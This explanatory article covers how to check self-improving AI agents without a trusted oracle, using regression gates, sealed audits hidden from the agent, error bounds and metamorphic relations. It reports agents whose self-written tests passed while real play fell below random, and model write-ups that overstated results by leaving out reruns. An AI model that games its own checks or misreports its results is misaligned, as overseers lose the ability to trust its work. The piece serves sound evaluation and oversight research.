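# Checking self-improving agents when no reliable oracle of correct behavior exists

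## What is the oracle problem, and why is it harder for agents that improve themselves?

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's observed behavior is correct. The simplest kind is a list of expected answers that the tester compares with the program's outputs. Many programs have no oracle for the inputs that matter, or none that is practical to use, and software engineers call this the oracle problem. The problem is harder for AI agents that improve themselves by repeatedly rewriting their own code, skills or rules and keeping some of the rewrites. Each new version must be judged, but often nobody can say in advance what it should do.

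For example, a program that plans a delivery van's route through thirty addresses should return the shortest one. There are more than 10^30 possible routes, too many to measure, and the practical way to find the shortest is to run this same kind of program. When the program returns a route of 212 kilometers, the tester has no known shortest distance to compare it with.

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker focused on programs that people write to find an answer they don't already have. She wrote that it is unusual for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to ...". *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* explains that testers instead use partial oracles, which rule out some wrong answers without supplying the right one. For example, few people can multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their heads, but anyone can tell that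 7,000,000 is wrong.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications on oracles and related topics and sorted the sources of oracle information into four groups: specified, derived, implicit and human.

A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program must do. For the van planner, the round must visit every address once, and no shorter round may exist. A computer can check the first requirement on thousands of randomly generated address lists, a method called property-based testing, but checking the second means solving the original problem again.

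A derived oracle comes from other sources, such as documentation, an earlier version or a second program. A tester might run another planner on the same addresses and investigate every disagreement (differential testing). Or the tester might use the fact that removing an address cannot make the shortest round longer (a metamorphic relation). *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) analyzed 137 studies of testing without a conventional oracle and found more research on metamorphic testing than on any other technique.

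Implicit oracles require no knowledge of vans. They rest on the assumption that crashes, hangs and memory leaks are nearly always faults. This makes them easy to apply, but they catch only faults with obvious symptoms. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had an AI coding agent write a small operating system and the compiler that builds it. Of the 113 defects in that system, 45 produced no error message. One of them turned every typed "b" into a backspace, so "build" appeared as "uild", but the machine kept running. A test that compared the machine's output with the expected text caught it.

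The remaining option is a human oracle, such as a driver who looks at the planned round and sees that it crosses the river four times. People bring knowledge that nobody has written down, but they are slow and expensive, and they soon fall behind when an agent produces a new version every few minutes.

All of these oracles make mistakes. In a miss, the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong. In a false alarm, the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, put the distinction formally. Write o(t, p) for "the oracle passes program p on test t", and corr(t, p) for "p really does behave correctly on t", judged by an ideal specification. Then:

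- an oracle is sound if o(t, p) ⇒ corr(t, p), so it has no misses;
- an oracle is complete if corr(t, p) ⇒ o(t, p), so it has no false alarms.

An oracle that passes everything is complete because it never raises a false alarm, but it is useless because it misses every fault. Anyone who reports a check's false alarms should therefore report its misses too. Staats and colleagues note that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because they may observe only part of what a program does.

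### One round of self-improvement

Each round starts with a version already in use, called the incumbent. The agent runs it and reads the feedback, which may include scores, logs, failed tests and recordings. It then writes a candidate to replace the incumbent, and a rule called the gate accepts or rejects the candidate. If the candidate is rejected, the incumbent stays and the agent tries again from there. The language model that does the rewriting usually stays the same. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studies a loop in which the agent stays fixed while the program it writes improves, and a new version is kept only if it performs the task better.

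A well-known example is "autoresearch", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in 2026. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise, as the blog post *karpathy/autoresearch* describes. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

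The gate in such a loop is an oracle for one narrow question, whether a rewrite caused a regression. A rewrite causes a regression if the candidate performs worse than the incumbent or lacks a wanted behavior the incumbent had. The gate misses when it lets a regression through, and it raises a false alarm when it rejects a harmless change. Suppose an agent proposes twenty rewrites, five of which cause regressions. A gate that accepts two of those five and rejects three of the fifteen harmless ones has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. A false alarm wastes one round's work, but after a miss the regressed candidate becomes the incumbent, and the agent builds the next round on top of it.

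### What trial and error changes

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) coined the term "heuristic learning" for self-improvement in which the agent improves code. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning adjusts the millions of numerical weights of a neural network in response to rewards. In heuristic learning, a coding agent edits a policy, the program that chooses the actions, along with its tests, notes and recordings. People can read the result, and explicit rules and tests can preserve old abilities. The system can still forget, because a new rule that fixes one failure may break an older case.

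Weng's agent worked on Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and its score rose from 387 to 507, then 839, then 864, the maximum. When the score stalled at 387, the policy already returned the ball reliably, so a test that checked only whether the paddle met the ball would have passed. But the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks. The agent found the problem by studying a video and the last few dozen steps of play, and it became clear only then that a good policy must also break such loops.

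A programmer who works from a fixed specification knows the criterion for correct behavior before writing the code, for example that a typed "build" must appear as "build". An agent that works by trial and error partly discovers the criterion as it goes, and a test it wrote in round three reflects what it understood about success at that point. Some tests should therefore be rewritten as the agent learns. This makes it hard to forbid the agent from changing its tests, and also hard to tell whether a new test is better or just easier to pass.

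The severity of this problem depends on where the true score is. Autoresearch is one of the easier cases because the agent can see a number within minutes, and everyone interprets it the same way.

A game has a score, but an experimenter can hide it from the agent. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite Atari policies, then scored the policies out of the agents' sight. They scored them under changed conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous action. A deployment score is a score of this kind, which the agent cannot see and which measures performance under the conditions of real use. Experiments that count a gate's misses and false alarms need a similar arrangement, because someone must know the correct answer while the gate works without it.

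In business, the score often exists but comes late or requires trying the change on real people. VentureBeat described a marketing version of Karpathy's loop in which the agent changes the subject line of a sales email, sends it, measures the share of positive replies, and keeps or discards the change. The reply rate is known only after people have received the email, so a gate that acts earlier has to rely on a substitute for it.

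Research quality has no agreed score. Two competent referees can disagree about the same paper, and no later measurement is sure to settle the matter. Autoresearch avoids this problem by measuring only whether a small model predicts text better, not whether any of the 20 findings is interesting. When the goal is to judge research quality, even a gate's miss rate is ill-defined, because nobody can say with authority which of the accepted candidates were worse. At most, one can measure how often the gate agrees with chosen judges.

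### Failure to discover and failure to retain

Suppose two agents each write a program to play a game in which the player must catch ten falling balls. Neither agent sees how many balls its program catches.

| Balls caught in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The final scores are almost equal, but agent A never found a good policy, while agent B found one in round 3 and overwrote it in round 4. A gate that rejected agent B's fourth version would have saved six balls. A gate could not have done much for agent A because none of its candidates was worth protecting. Agent A needed better ideas or better feedback.

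Guo and colleagues call these failure to discover and failure to retain, and their experiments likely include both. In Pong, six of the seven models they tested finished at −21, the lowest possible score, which looks like failure to discover. In one Breakout run without any protection, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The agent twice found a decent policy and lost it, finishing a third below its best score. Weng's agent, which could read its score after every trial, reached 864 in Breakout. The comparison is loose because the models and game conditions differed, but an agent that can see its score can at least return to its best version.

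### Why "did it get worse?" is the easier question

In the van example, nobody knows the length m of the shortest round. But if the old planner returns a round of 212 kilometers for a list of addresses and the new planner returns one of 219 for the same list, the new one did worse there by (219 − m) − (212 − m) = 7 kilometers, whatever m is. Any measurement error that affects both versions equally also cancels out. The old version is always available for this comparison because it is the one in use.

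Software engineers have long relied on regression testing, which assumes that the previous version of a program can serve as an oracle for functions that already exist. According to Barr and colleagues, the old oracle still works after a bug fix and needs extending after a feature is added, but when the requirements themselves change, the new oracle must contradict the old one on at least one input. In ordinary development, somebody knows which kind of change is being made, but a self-improving agent's rewrites aren't labeled by kind.

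Weng's agent raised its Breakout score from 387 to 507 by making the paddle aim slightly away from the ball's predicted landing point whenever no points had come for a long time. A gate that required the incumbent's moves would have rejected this change, while one that compared scores would have kept it. When outcomes are visible, it is therefore safest to compare those rather than moves.

Cao and colleagues provide some evidence of how well comparing outcomes can detect failures. They froze programs, changed the environment around them, and tested a rule that raises an alarm when a program's count of successes falls below half of its own earlier average, without specifying correct play. The rule missed 7% and 9% of the failures in two arcade games and 8% in a task of adding and removing servers, and it raised alarms in at most 5% of the episodes in which nothing had changed. These figures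 somewhat overstate how well the rule works, because the experimenters defined a failure as the loss of more than half of the original performance, which is nearly what the rule measures. The programs also failed because their environment changed, not because they had been rewritten.

Such a rule would miss smaller losses, and these add up. If a gate allows each new version to perform 5% worse than the incumbent, ten such drops leave 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the original performance. A candidate can also pass the comparison and still be bad if the incumbent is a bad policy.

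The rule also requires a count of successes to compare with the earlier average. In another task that Cao and colleagues used, a program gathers data from several applications into a daily report but cannot observe whether the report is correct. The experimenters had no such count for this task, so they could not apply the rule.

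## Can an agent's own tests tell whether it has improved?

An agent that has no trusted score can write its own tests and keep the rewrites that pass them. This is easy, but one wrong belief can spoil both the program and its tests because the agent writes both. Suppose the agent thinks that the paddle in Breakout should always sit directly below the ball. It writes a policy that keeps the paddle there and a test that checks whether the paddle stays there. The policy passes without cheating, but it misses fast, angled balls because the paddle arrives late. *Learning Beyond Gradients* lists overly narrow tests as one way self-improving programs lose abilities.

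Guo and colleagues studied how well the tests a model writes for itself track real performance. They gave seven language models a weak starting policy and some starting tests for each of five Atari games, and each model edited both for ten rounds. The model could read the current policy, the tests, their output and the earlier decisions to accept or reject its rewrites. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1, typically the share of tests that the policy passed. The hidden deployment score was an average over 30 complete games.

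### High self-scores and poor play

In the runs without protection for the incumbent, all 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final policies scored worse in deployment than a player who presses buttons at random. GPT-5.5's policy for the submarine game Seaquest had a perfect self-score but scored zero in deployment, against 68 for random play. In Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini-3-Flash had the best deployment score of the seven models (1,572) and the lowest self-score (0.81). DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a self-score of 0.97 in the same game but scored 204 in deployment, a third less than random play.

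The count of 15 includes the six Pong policies that finished at −21, only slightly below random play's −20.7. Without Pong, 9 of 28 policies fell below random play, and four of the nine came from one model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The Pong policies still failed completely, and their self-scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.00.

A self-score of 1.00 means only that the policy passed the tests that came with it, and doesn't guarantee any particular game score. Each candidate comes with its own edited tests, so a 1.00 in round 3 and a 1.00 in round 8 may measure different things. Because the self-score stays near the top whatever happens, it gives a gate very little evidence of whether a candidate is worse.

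Lenient tests may not explain the whole gap. A test could be accurate for a game that carries out every command but wrong about the hidden games, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead. In that case, the remedy would be to tell the agent more about the conditions of use rather than to make its tests harder.

Agents also overrate their work outside games. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, both models' write-ups overstated the results. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. One write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other left them out. Checks that run during normal use have a related weakness. Cao and colleagues had agents write such checks, which missed at least half of the failures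 in four of five task domains.

### Six ways to accept a rewrite

If the trouble were only that agents weaken their tests, rules about the tests should fix it. Guo and colleagues compared six conditions in Breakout:

- **No protection.** Each rewrite replaces the incumbent.
- **Stricter tests only.** The agent may change its tests only in ways that strengthen them, so it cannot delete an inconvenient one.
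- **Beat a baseline.** The candidate must do better than a trivial policy on the agent's own check. This guards against tests that any policy would pass.
- **Self-test gate.** The agent's own tests decide. After a rejection, the system restores the incumbent policy together with the incumbent's tests.
- **Sealed audit.** The experimenters' hidden games decide, and the agent learns only whether the system accepted its candidate.
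- **Leaky audit.** The same hidden games decide, but the agent sees the audit scores after a rejection.

The table shows the final deployment scores, each a mean of three runs. For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Leaky audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
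| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| Average | 9.1 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 9.6 (five models) | 21.5 | 15.4 |

The two rules about tests did not help. Under each, four of the six models finished lower than with no protection, although with three runs per model some of those declines may be chance. Neither rule compares the candidate with the incumbent. Guo and colleagues explain that an agent can make its tests stricter for situations that rarely come up in play, and that a candidate can easily beat a trivial policy after losing much of what the incumbent could do.

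The sealed audit gave the highest average, and all six models did better with it than without protection. The evidence is stronger for some models than others. For Gemini-3-Flash, the means and ranges imply that every run with the audit scored above 17 and every unprotected run scored below 9. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest mean in the table, but its three audited runs differed by as much as 52 points. Its worst audited run scored at most 18, while its best unprotected run scored at least 31.

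### The sealed gate step by step

Guo and colleagues call their gate SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. "Exogenous" means that the deciding evidence comes from outside the agent. One round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a candidate policy and candidate tests. If the submission fails basic validity checks, the system keeps the incumbent and the round ends.
2. The candidate's tests produce a self-score. The system records it for later analysis but does not use it to decide.
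3. The system plays a fixed set of hidden games with the incumbent and with the candidate. It repeats each game several times and averages the scores, which gives b for the incumbent and c for the candidate. These games do not overlap with the agent's training games, its tests or the final deployment evaluation.
4. The system computes an allowance for small losses, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where ρ is a fixed fraction and δ_min a fixed minimum.
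5. If c ≥ b − δ, the candidate and its tests replace the incumbent. Otherwise the system keeps the old policy and the old tests.
6. The agent receives one word, accept or reject. It never sees the hidden games, the scores or the allowance.

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and δ_min is 1. If the incumbent scores 14.2 in the audit, the allowance is 1.42, so a candidate needs at least 12.78. A candidate that scores 13 passes despite scoring lower than the incumbent, and one that scores 8 fails. If the incumbent scores only 3, a tenth of that is 0.3 points. Luck alone can easily produce a larger difference, so the minimum allowance of 1 applies and a candidate needs at least 2.

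The experimenters choose the games, so the agent cannot pick easy ones. Keeping the audit secret stops its score from becoming a new target. The leaky audit tested whether secrecy matters by letting the models see the scores. Five of the six models finished lower than they did under the secret audit, and the other finished level. About 60% of the total difference comes from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose runs varied the most, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The audit also cannot stay completely secret, because each accept or reject decision reveals a little about it, and these leaks can add up with repeated use.

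### A limit on every gate

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a cleverer gate cannot make up for poor evidence. A gate bases its decision on some body of evidence, such as test results, logs and the agent's notes. Let R be the set of all evidence that leads the gate to reject. The two error rates are then:

- false-alarm rate: α = P(R | the candidate is harmless)
- miss rate: β = 1 − P(R | the candidate is a regression)

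Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P(R | regression) − P(R | harmless)].

The expression in brackets measures how much more often the gate rejects regressions than harmless candidates. It cannot exceed the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to the same event. Therefore

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

If the evidence looks the same in both situations, TV is 0 and the error rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. If the evidence always differs between them, TV is 1 and the bound allows a perfect gate. The bound also applies to a gate that makes some decisions at random, because its error rates are averages over gates that satisfy the bound.

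If the distance is 0.2, the error rates must add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. For example, the agent's tests might all pass for 95% of harmless candidates and for 75% of regressions. A gate that rejects whenever a test fails would then have 5% false alarms and 75% misses, which add up to the 80% minimum. If five of twenty rewrites are regressions, this gate will let through almost four of them on average. To bring misses down to 10%, it would have to reject at least 70% of the harmless candidates.

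Kandasamy, Bai and Fu (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam's method*, prove the same bound and show that a gate always reaches it by rejecting a change when the evidence is more likely under a regression than under a harmless change. A gate that follows this rule can reduce the sum of its error rates only with better evidence.

More tests can provide better evidence if their results are independent. With ten independent sets of tests, each with the failure rates above, a gate that rejects when at least two sets fail has about 9% false alarms and 24% misses, so the sum of the two error rates falls from 80% to 33%. But if all ten sets rest on the same belief about where the paddle should be, they will pass or fail together and provide little more evidence than one set.

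The bound gives no reason to expect a small distance in any particular case, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show an agent's own evidence is always uninformative. The bound also applies to an outside audit, which helps only if its results differ more between harmless changes and regressions than the results of the agent's own tests do.

### How much does the audit add?

In the Breakout comparison of six conditions, the sealed audit looks far better than the self-test gate. But the experimenters did not give every condition the same number of candidates, so extra search might explain some of the gain. They therefore ran a smaller pilot in Breakout with four models and equal numbers of candidates. It produced these averages:

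| | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final deployment score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Loss from best to final score | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Candidates rejected | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

The sealed audit gained 7.7 points over no protection, and the self-test gate gained 6.2, or about 80% as much. Adding the loss back to the final score gives the best score each condition reached: 14.6, 14.4 and 15.8. The agents found policies of similar quality in all three conditions, but the unprotected agents then overwrote theirs. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to keep the incumbent policy, and the agents' own tests were good enough for deciding when to keep it.

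This result is more favorable to self-authored tests than the self-scores suggest. A gate that rejected at random would protect bad incumbents as often as good ones, so the small losses suggest that the tests carried some information about regressions. MiniMax-M2.7 is an exception, since its self-test gate rejected nothing while the sealed audit rejected eight candidates. However, its final scores were only 1.6 and 2.5, so there was little to protect in either case.

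The two experiments gave different results for the self-test gate. In the larger one, the five models that finished with this gate averaged 9.6, against 9.8 for the same models without protection. In the pilot, the gate nearly doubled the score. This discrepancy may be due to the different numbers of candidates or to chance, since the pilot appears to have only one run for each model and condition. On this evidence, an agent's own tests can be enough to protect a good policy, but they can't be relied on to do so.

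The sealed audit was also wrong at times. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gate accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 later candidates. The second accepted version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit had ranked the two versions in the wrong order, so the gate kept the worse one for the rest of the run. The final deployment score of 13.8 was only slightly better than the 12.2 of an unprotected run. An audit with a limited number of games can misrank versions because of sampling error or because its games differ from real use.

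In three other games, the final score was higher with the audit in nine of twelve combinations of game and model, unchanged in two and slightly lower in one. GPT-5.5 went from 272 to 640 in Space Invaders, far more than the variation between runs. Its rise from 779 to 801 in Ms. Pac-Man is negligible, because the runs differed by hundreds of points. In Pong, GPT-5.5 finished at −21 without protection and at −6 with the audit, so an agent with a very low final score may still have useful ideas but lose each small advance before it can build on it. These comparisons did not include a self-test gate, so they cannot show how much of the gain required outside evidence.

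Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement requires at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control, but their results support only the weaker claim that such a signal helps. It made the gate more dependable and, in the pilot, added 1.5 points to what the agents achieved with their own tests. The signal came from the game's score, a trusted oracle that many tasks, such as judging research papers, lack.

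### Self-written tests with some outside evidence

Agents do much better when they can practice against a real score. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite policies for 16 simulated tasks, including driving, walking and finding a way through locked rooms. Each agent could run 128 practice episodes, and a server returned the true scores and recordings. The server then picked the best version on 16 hidden cases and scored it on 32 others. GPT-5.5 beat random play in all 16 tasks, whereas in the Atari experiments of Guo and colleagues it fell below random play in two of five games. The two studies used different tasks, however, and the *EvoPolicyGym* server chose the best version from the whole run, so a late regression could not ruin the result.

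The practice scores also let agents undo their own mistakes. In the car-racing task, GPT-5.5 removed a small steering correction, saw that this helped in one case but hurt performance more broadly, and put it back. Even with real scores, though, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3 solved none of the three tasks with locked doors. This design may also offer a way to give an agent scores without risking a leaky audit, because the agent sees scores from practice episodes, while the choice of which version to keep depends on different, hidden episodes.

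An outside signal can be as small as a pass-or-fail result. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used one session of a language model to write skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for professional tasks, and a separate session to write tests for them. The test writer could read the task and the finished output, but not the skill or the first session's reasoning, which made it less likely to repeat the same mistakes. Whenever a skill passed these tests, the system ran it against a hidden set of correct tests and reported only pass or fail. A fail meant the test writer's own tests were too weak, so it wrote harder ones. The resulting skills raised the pass rate from 30.6% to 71.1%.

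That gain does not show that a separate test writer is enough. The hidden tests could reject a skill up to five times before the process ended, and the same tests defined success. A company copying this method would need correct tests for each task on which it improved a skill.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, use trusted evidence to check the judge instead of the work. In their system, AI writers and AI reviewers improve side by side. One reviewer stays fixed for a period and grades all the writers' papers, while other reviewers compete to replace it. A rival succeeds only if it does better on a fixed set of papers with known accept or reject decisions. This set is an anchor, a small body of trusted evidence that the agents do not control. After each replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from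 different judges are not comparable. When an agent keeps editing its own tests, its old and new scores are not comparable either, but the agent usually keeps the old ones.

Under this arrangement, the share of papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The result is more convincing because the panel was separate from the reviewer that had guided the search, but the panel's members were still AI. The anchor also shows only whether a reviewer agrees with past decisions about papers. If those decisions favored fashionable topics or polished prose, the new reviewer can learn the same preferences and pass them on to the writers.

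## What can a metamorphic relation establish about an agent?

When nobody can supply the right answer for an input, a tester can still check whether a program's answers to related inputs are consistent. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run a sine program on 1 and on π − 1 (about 2.1416) and compare the results. A correct program returns 0.8415 both times, but one that treats its inputs as degrees instead of radians returns 0.0175 and 0.0374. At least one of these must be wrong, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the sine of 1.

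An equation used in this way is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a known way. The tester starts with a source input (here 1) and derives a follow-up input from it (here π − 1). *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to find errors that earlier tests had missed, by building new tests from those a program had apparently passed. The method works without an oracle, but it generally requires knowledge of the problem.

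Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write a metamorphic relation for a program P and inputs x and y as

r_i(x, y) ⇒ r_o(P(x), P(y)).

Here r_i is the relation between the inputs (y = π − x), and r_o is the relation that the outputs must then satisfy (they are equal). If r_i holds and r_o fails, the program is incorrect. But an incorrect program can still satisfy the sine relation, for example by always returning 0 or by returning twice the sine. In the terms of Staats and colleagues, a valid relation gives a complete oracle, which raises no false alarms, but not a sound one, because it can miss faults.

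### Mirroring a game

The same idea works for a policy. If a tester reflects the Breakout screen left to right, the policy's moves should swap too. Write s for a state of the game, M(s) for its mirror image, π(s) for the policy's move, and σ for the operation that exchanges "left" and "right" and leaves "stay" alone. The relation is

π(M(s)) = σ(π(s)).

Suppose the screen is 100 units wide, and the policy the agent wrote predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle toward that point. The policy accounts for bounces off the right wall but not the left. The ball is at 10, moving left, and will travel 30 units horizontally before it reaches the paddle's height. It will bounce off the left wall and land at 20, but the policy predicts −20. The paddle is at 5, so the policy moves it left.

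In the mirror image, the ball starts at 90 and travels right, and the paddle is at 95. The policy correctly predicts that the ball will bounce and land at 80, so it moves the paddle left again. The relation requires opposite moves, so the tester knows that something is wrong without working out the best move in either state.

A reflection relation makes sense only if the game is symmetric under that reflection. In Atari Pong the agent's paddle is always on the right, so a left-right reflection produces a screen that never occurs in play. The tester would have to flip the screen top to bottom instead.

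A policy can satisfy the mirror relation and still play badly. A policy that never moves the paddle satisfies it, because the mirror image of "stay" is "stay", but misses nearly every ball. A policy that always moves the paddle away from the ball also satisfies it. More generally, whenever a policy satisfies the relation, so does the policy that makes the opposite move in every state.

A violation is more informative than a pass, since a policy with no violations can still make any number of mistakes. If each state has exactly one best move, every inconsistent pair of moves contains at least one mistake. A policy that violates the relation in 10% of mirrored pairs therefore chooses wrongly in at least 5% of states. If two moves are equally good, however, an inconsistent pair may be a false alarm.

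This makes the violation rate a poor target for a self-improving agent. Suppose the incumbent violates the relation in 10% of pairs, with one right and one wrong move in each, and plays perfectly otherwise. The agent writes a candidate that works out the incumbent's moves for both the current state and its mirror image, and keeps the paddle still whenever they are inconsistent. If the paddle needed to move in those states, the results are:

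| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored pairs that violate the relation | 10% | 0% |
| States with a wrong move | 5% | 10% |

The violation rate has fallen to zero while the number of mistakes has doubled. The game score would probably fall, but a gate that checked only the violation rate would accept the candidate.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by combining relations with a score. The researchers extract rules from a trained policy. One rule for the maze game PAC-Man is to go north if there is a pellet to the north, a certain ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks either direction. They use the game's symmetries to turn this into similar rules for other directions, then force the policy to follow the new rules and measure whether it earns more reward. If it does, the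 policy had learned what to do in one situation but not in a matching one. They found such weaknesses in PAC-Man and highway-driving games. Without a trusted score, they would have known that the policy was inconsistent, but not which moves to change.

### How much a relation can prove

Some relations establish much more than the mirror relation does. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for programs meant to compute a linear function, one where f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the equation.

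Consider arithmetic modulo 101, in which the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. The linear functions are then f(x) = cx, where c is any number from 0 to 100. Let r be the share of all pairs (x, y) for which the equation fails. The theorem is:

**If r < 2/9, then f differs from some linear function on at most r/2 of the inputs.**

It follows from two bounds that Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, presents. Let d be the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. Then:

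- r ≥ 3d − 6d² for every d;
- r ≥ 2/9 whenever d ≥ 1/4.

The equation must fail if f differs from the linear function at exactly one of the three points x, y and x + y. It differs at x with probability d, at both x and y with probability d², and at both x and x + y with probability d². It therefore differs at x alone with probability at least d − 2d². The same holds for each of the other two points, so the equation fails with probability at least 3d − 6d².

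If r < 2/9, the second bound implies d < 1/4, and the first bound then implies that d is below about 0.09. For d this small, 3d − 6d² is at least 2d, so r ≥ 2d and therefore d ≤ r/2.

The test needs few runs, no matter how many inputs there are. If the equation failed for at least 2% of pairs, the program would pass 300 random tests in a row with a probability of at most 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore be confident that the program agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs.

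A lower pass rate may prove very little. *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to their Self-Convolutions* describes a function that divides a number by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The equation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) fails only when x and y both round up or both round down, which happens for 2/9 of pairs, so the function passes about 78% of tests. But if the inputs are numbers modulo 243 and the outputs are numbers modulo 81, it agrees with each linear function on only three of the 243 inputs.

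Even a perfect pass rate does not show which linear function the program computes. Suppose a program should compute 3x modulo 101 but computes 5x instead. It passes every test, because 5x + 5y = 5(x + y), yet its answer is right only for x = 0. A function that always returns 0 also passes, like the policy that never moves. Knowing a single correct value, such as 3 for the input 1, is enough to rule out both.

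If the program is only close to linear, it might be wrong at 1. The tester can work around this by computing f(1 + y) − f(y) for several random values of y, a method that *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains for functions of bits. If the program disagrees with a linear function on 1% of inputs, each of these differences equals that function's value at 1 with a probability of at least 98%. A majority vote among three of them is wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

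Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld built the known value into a second test, which *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) calls the neighbor test. For a program meant to compute 3x, it checks that f(x + 1) = f(x) + 3. The program that computes 5x fails this test for every x. The neighbor test is also a metamorphic relation, but it contains an anchor, the number 3, which somebody has to know.

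One known value is enough here because the linear equation connects every input to all the others. From f(1), a tester can compute f(2) = f(1) + f(1), then f(3), and so on. The mirror relation connects each state only to its mirror image, so knowing the right move in one state gives the right move in just one other. In a game with 1,000 mirrored pairs of states and three possible moves, 3^1000 policies satisfy the relation, and a tester would need to know 1,000 right moves, one from each pair, to determine the whole policy.

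### Comparing harder and easier states

In a game, different moves can lead to equally good results, and a bad result does not always mean a bad decision. For example, a car may crash because the traffic left it no way out. To know whether a crash was avoidable, a tester would apparently need to know how the best possible driver would have done in the same traffic.

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find faults in a policy without knowing the best policy. Suppose a policy drives safely through heavy traffic but crashes when the tester removes one car and runs it again. The moves that worked in heavier traffic would have worked here too, so the crash was avoidable and the policy is at fault.

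More formally, a state t relaxes a state s if every policy that starts from s has a counterpart that starts from t and succeeds under the same chance events whenever the original does. Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. If π fails more often from the easier state t, then

F(π, t) > F(π, s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t).

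The tester observes the inequality on the left. The middle one holds because no policy can do better than the best, and the one on the right holds because t is at least as easy as s. Together they let the tester conclude, without calculating F*, that π fails from t more often than necessary.

The argument requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a clear failure condition, such as a crash. Somebody must therefore have already decided that crashes are bad, and the relation shows only which ones were avoidable. Eniser and colleagues also assume that the policy has no memory and makes no random choices, although they say these restrictions can be lifted in principle.

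The relaxed state must also actually be easier. In the highway game, the other cars keep their lanes and speeds, so removing one cannot make driving harder. On a real road, another driver might speed up to fill the gap. Small changes work best, because a policy that succeeds in a hard state will rarely fail in a much easier one.

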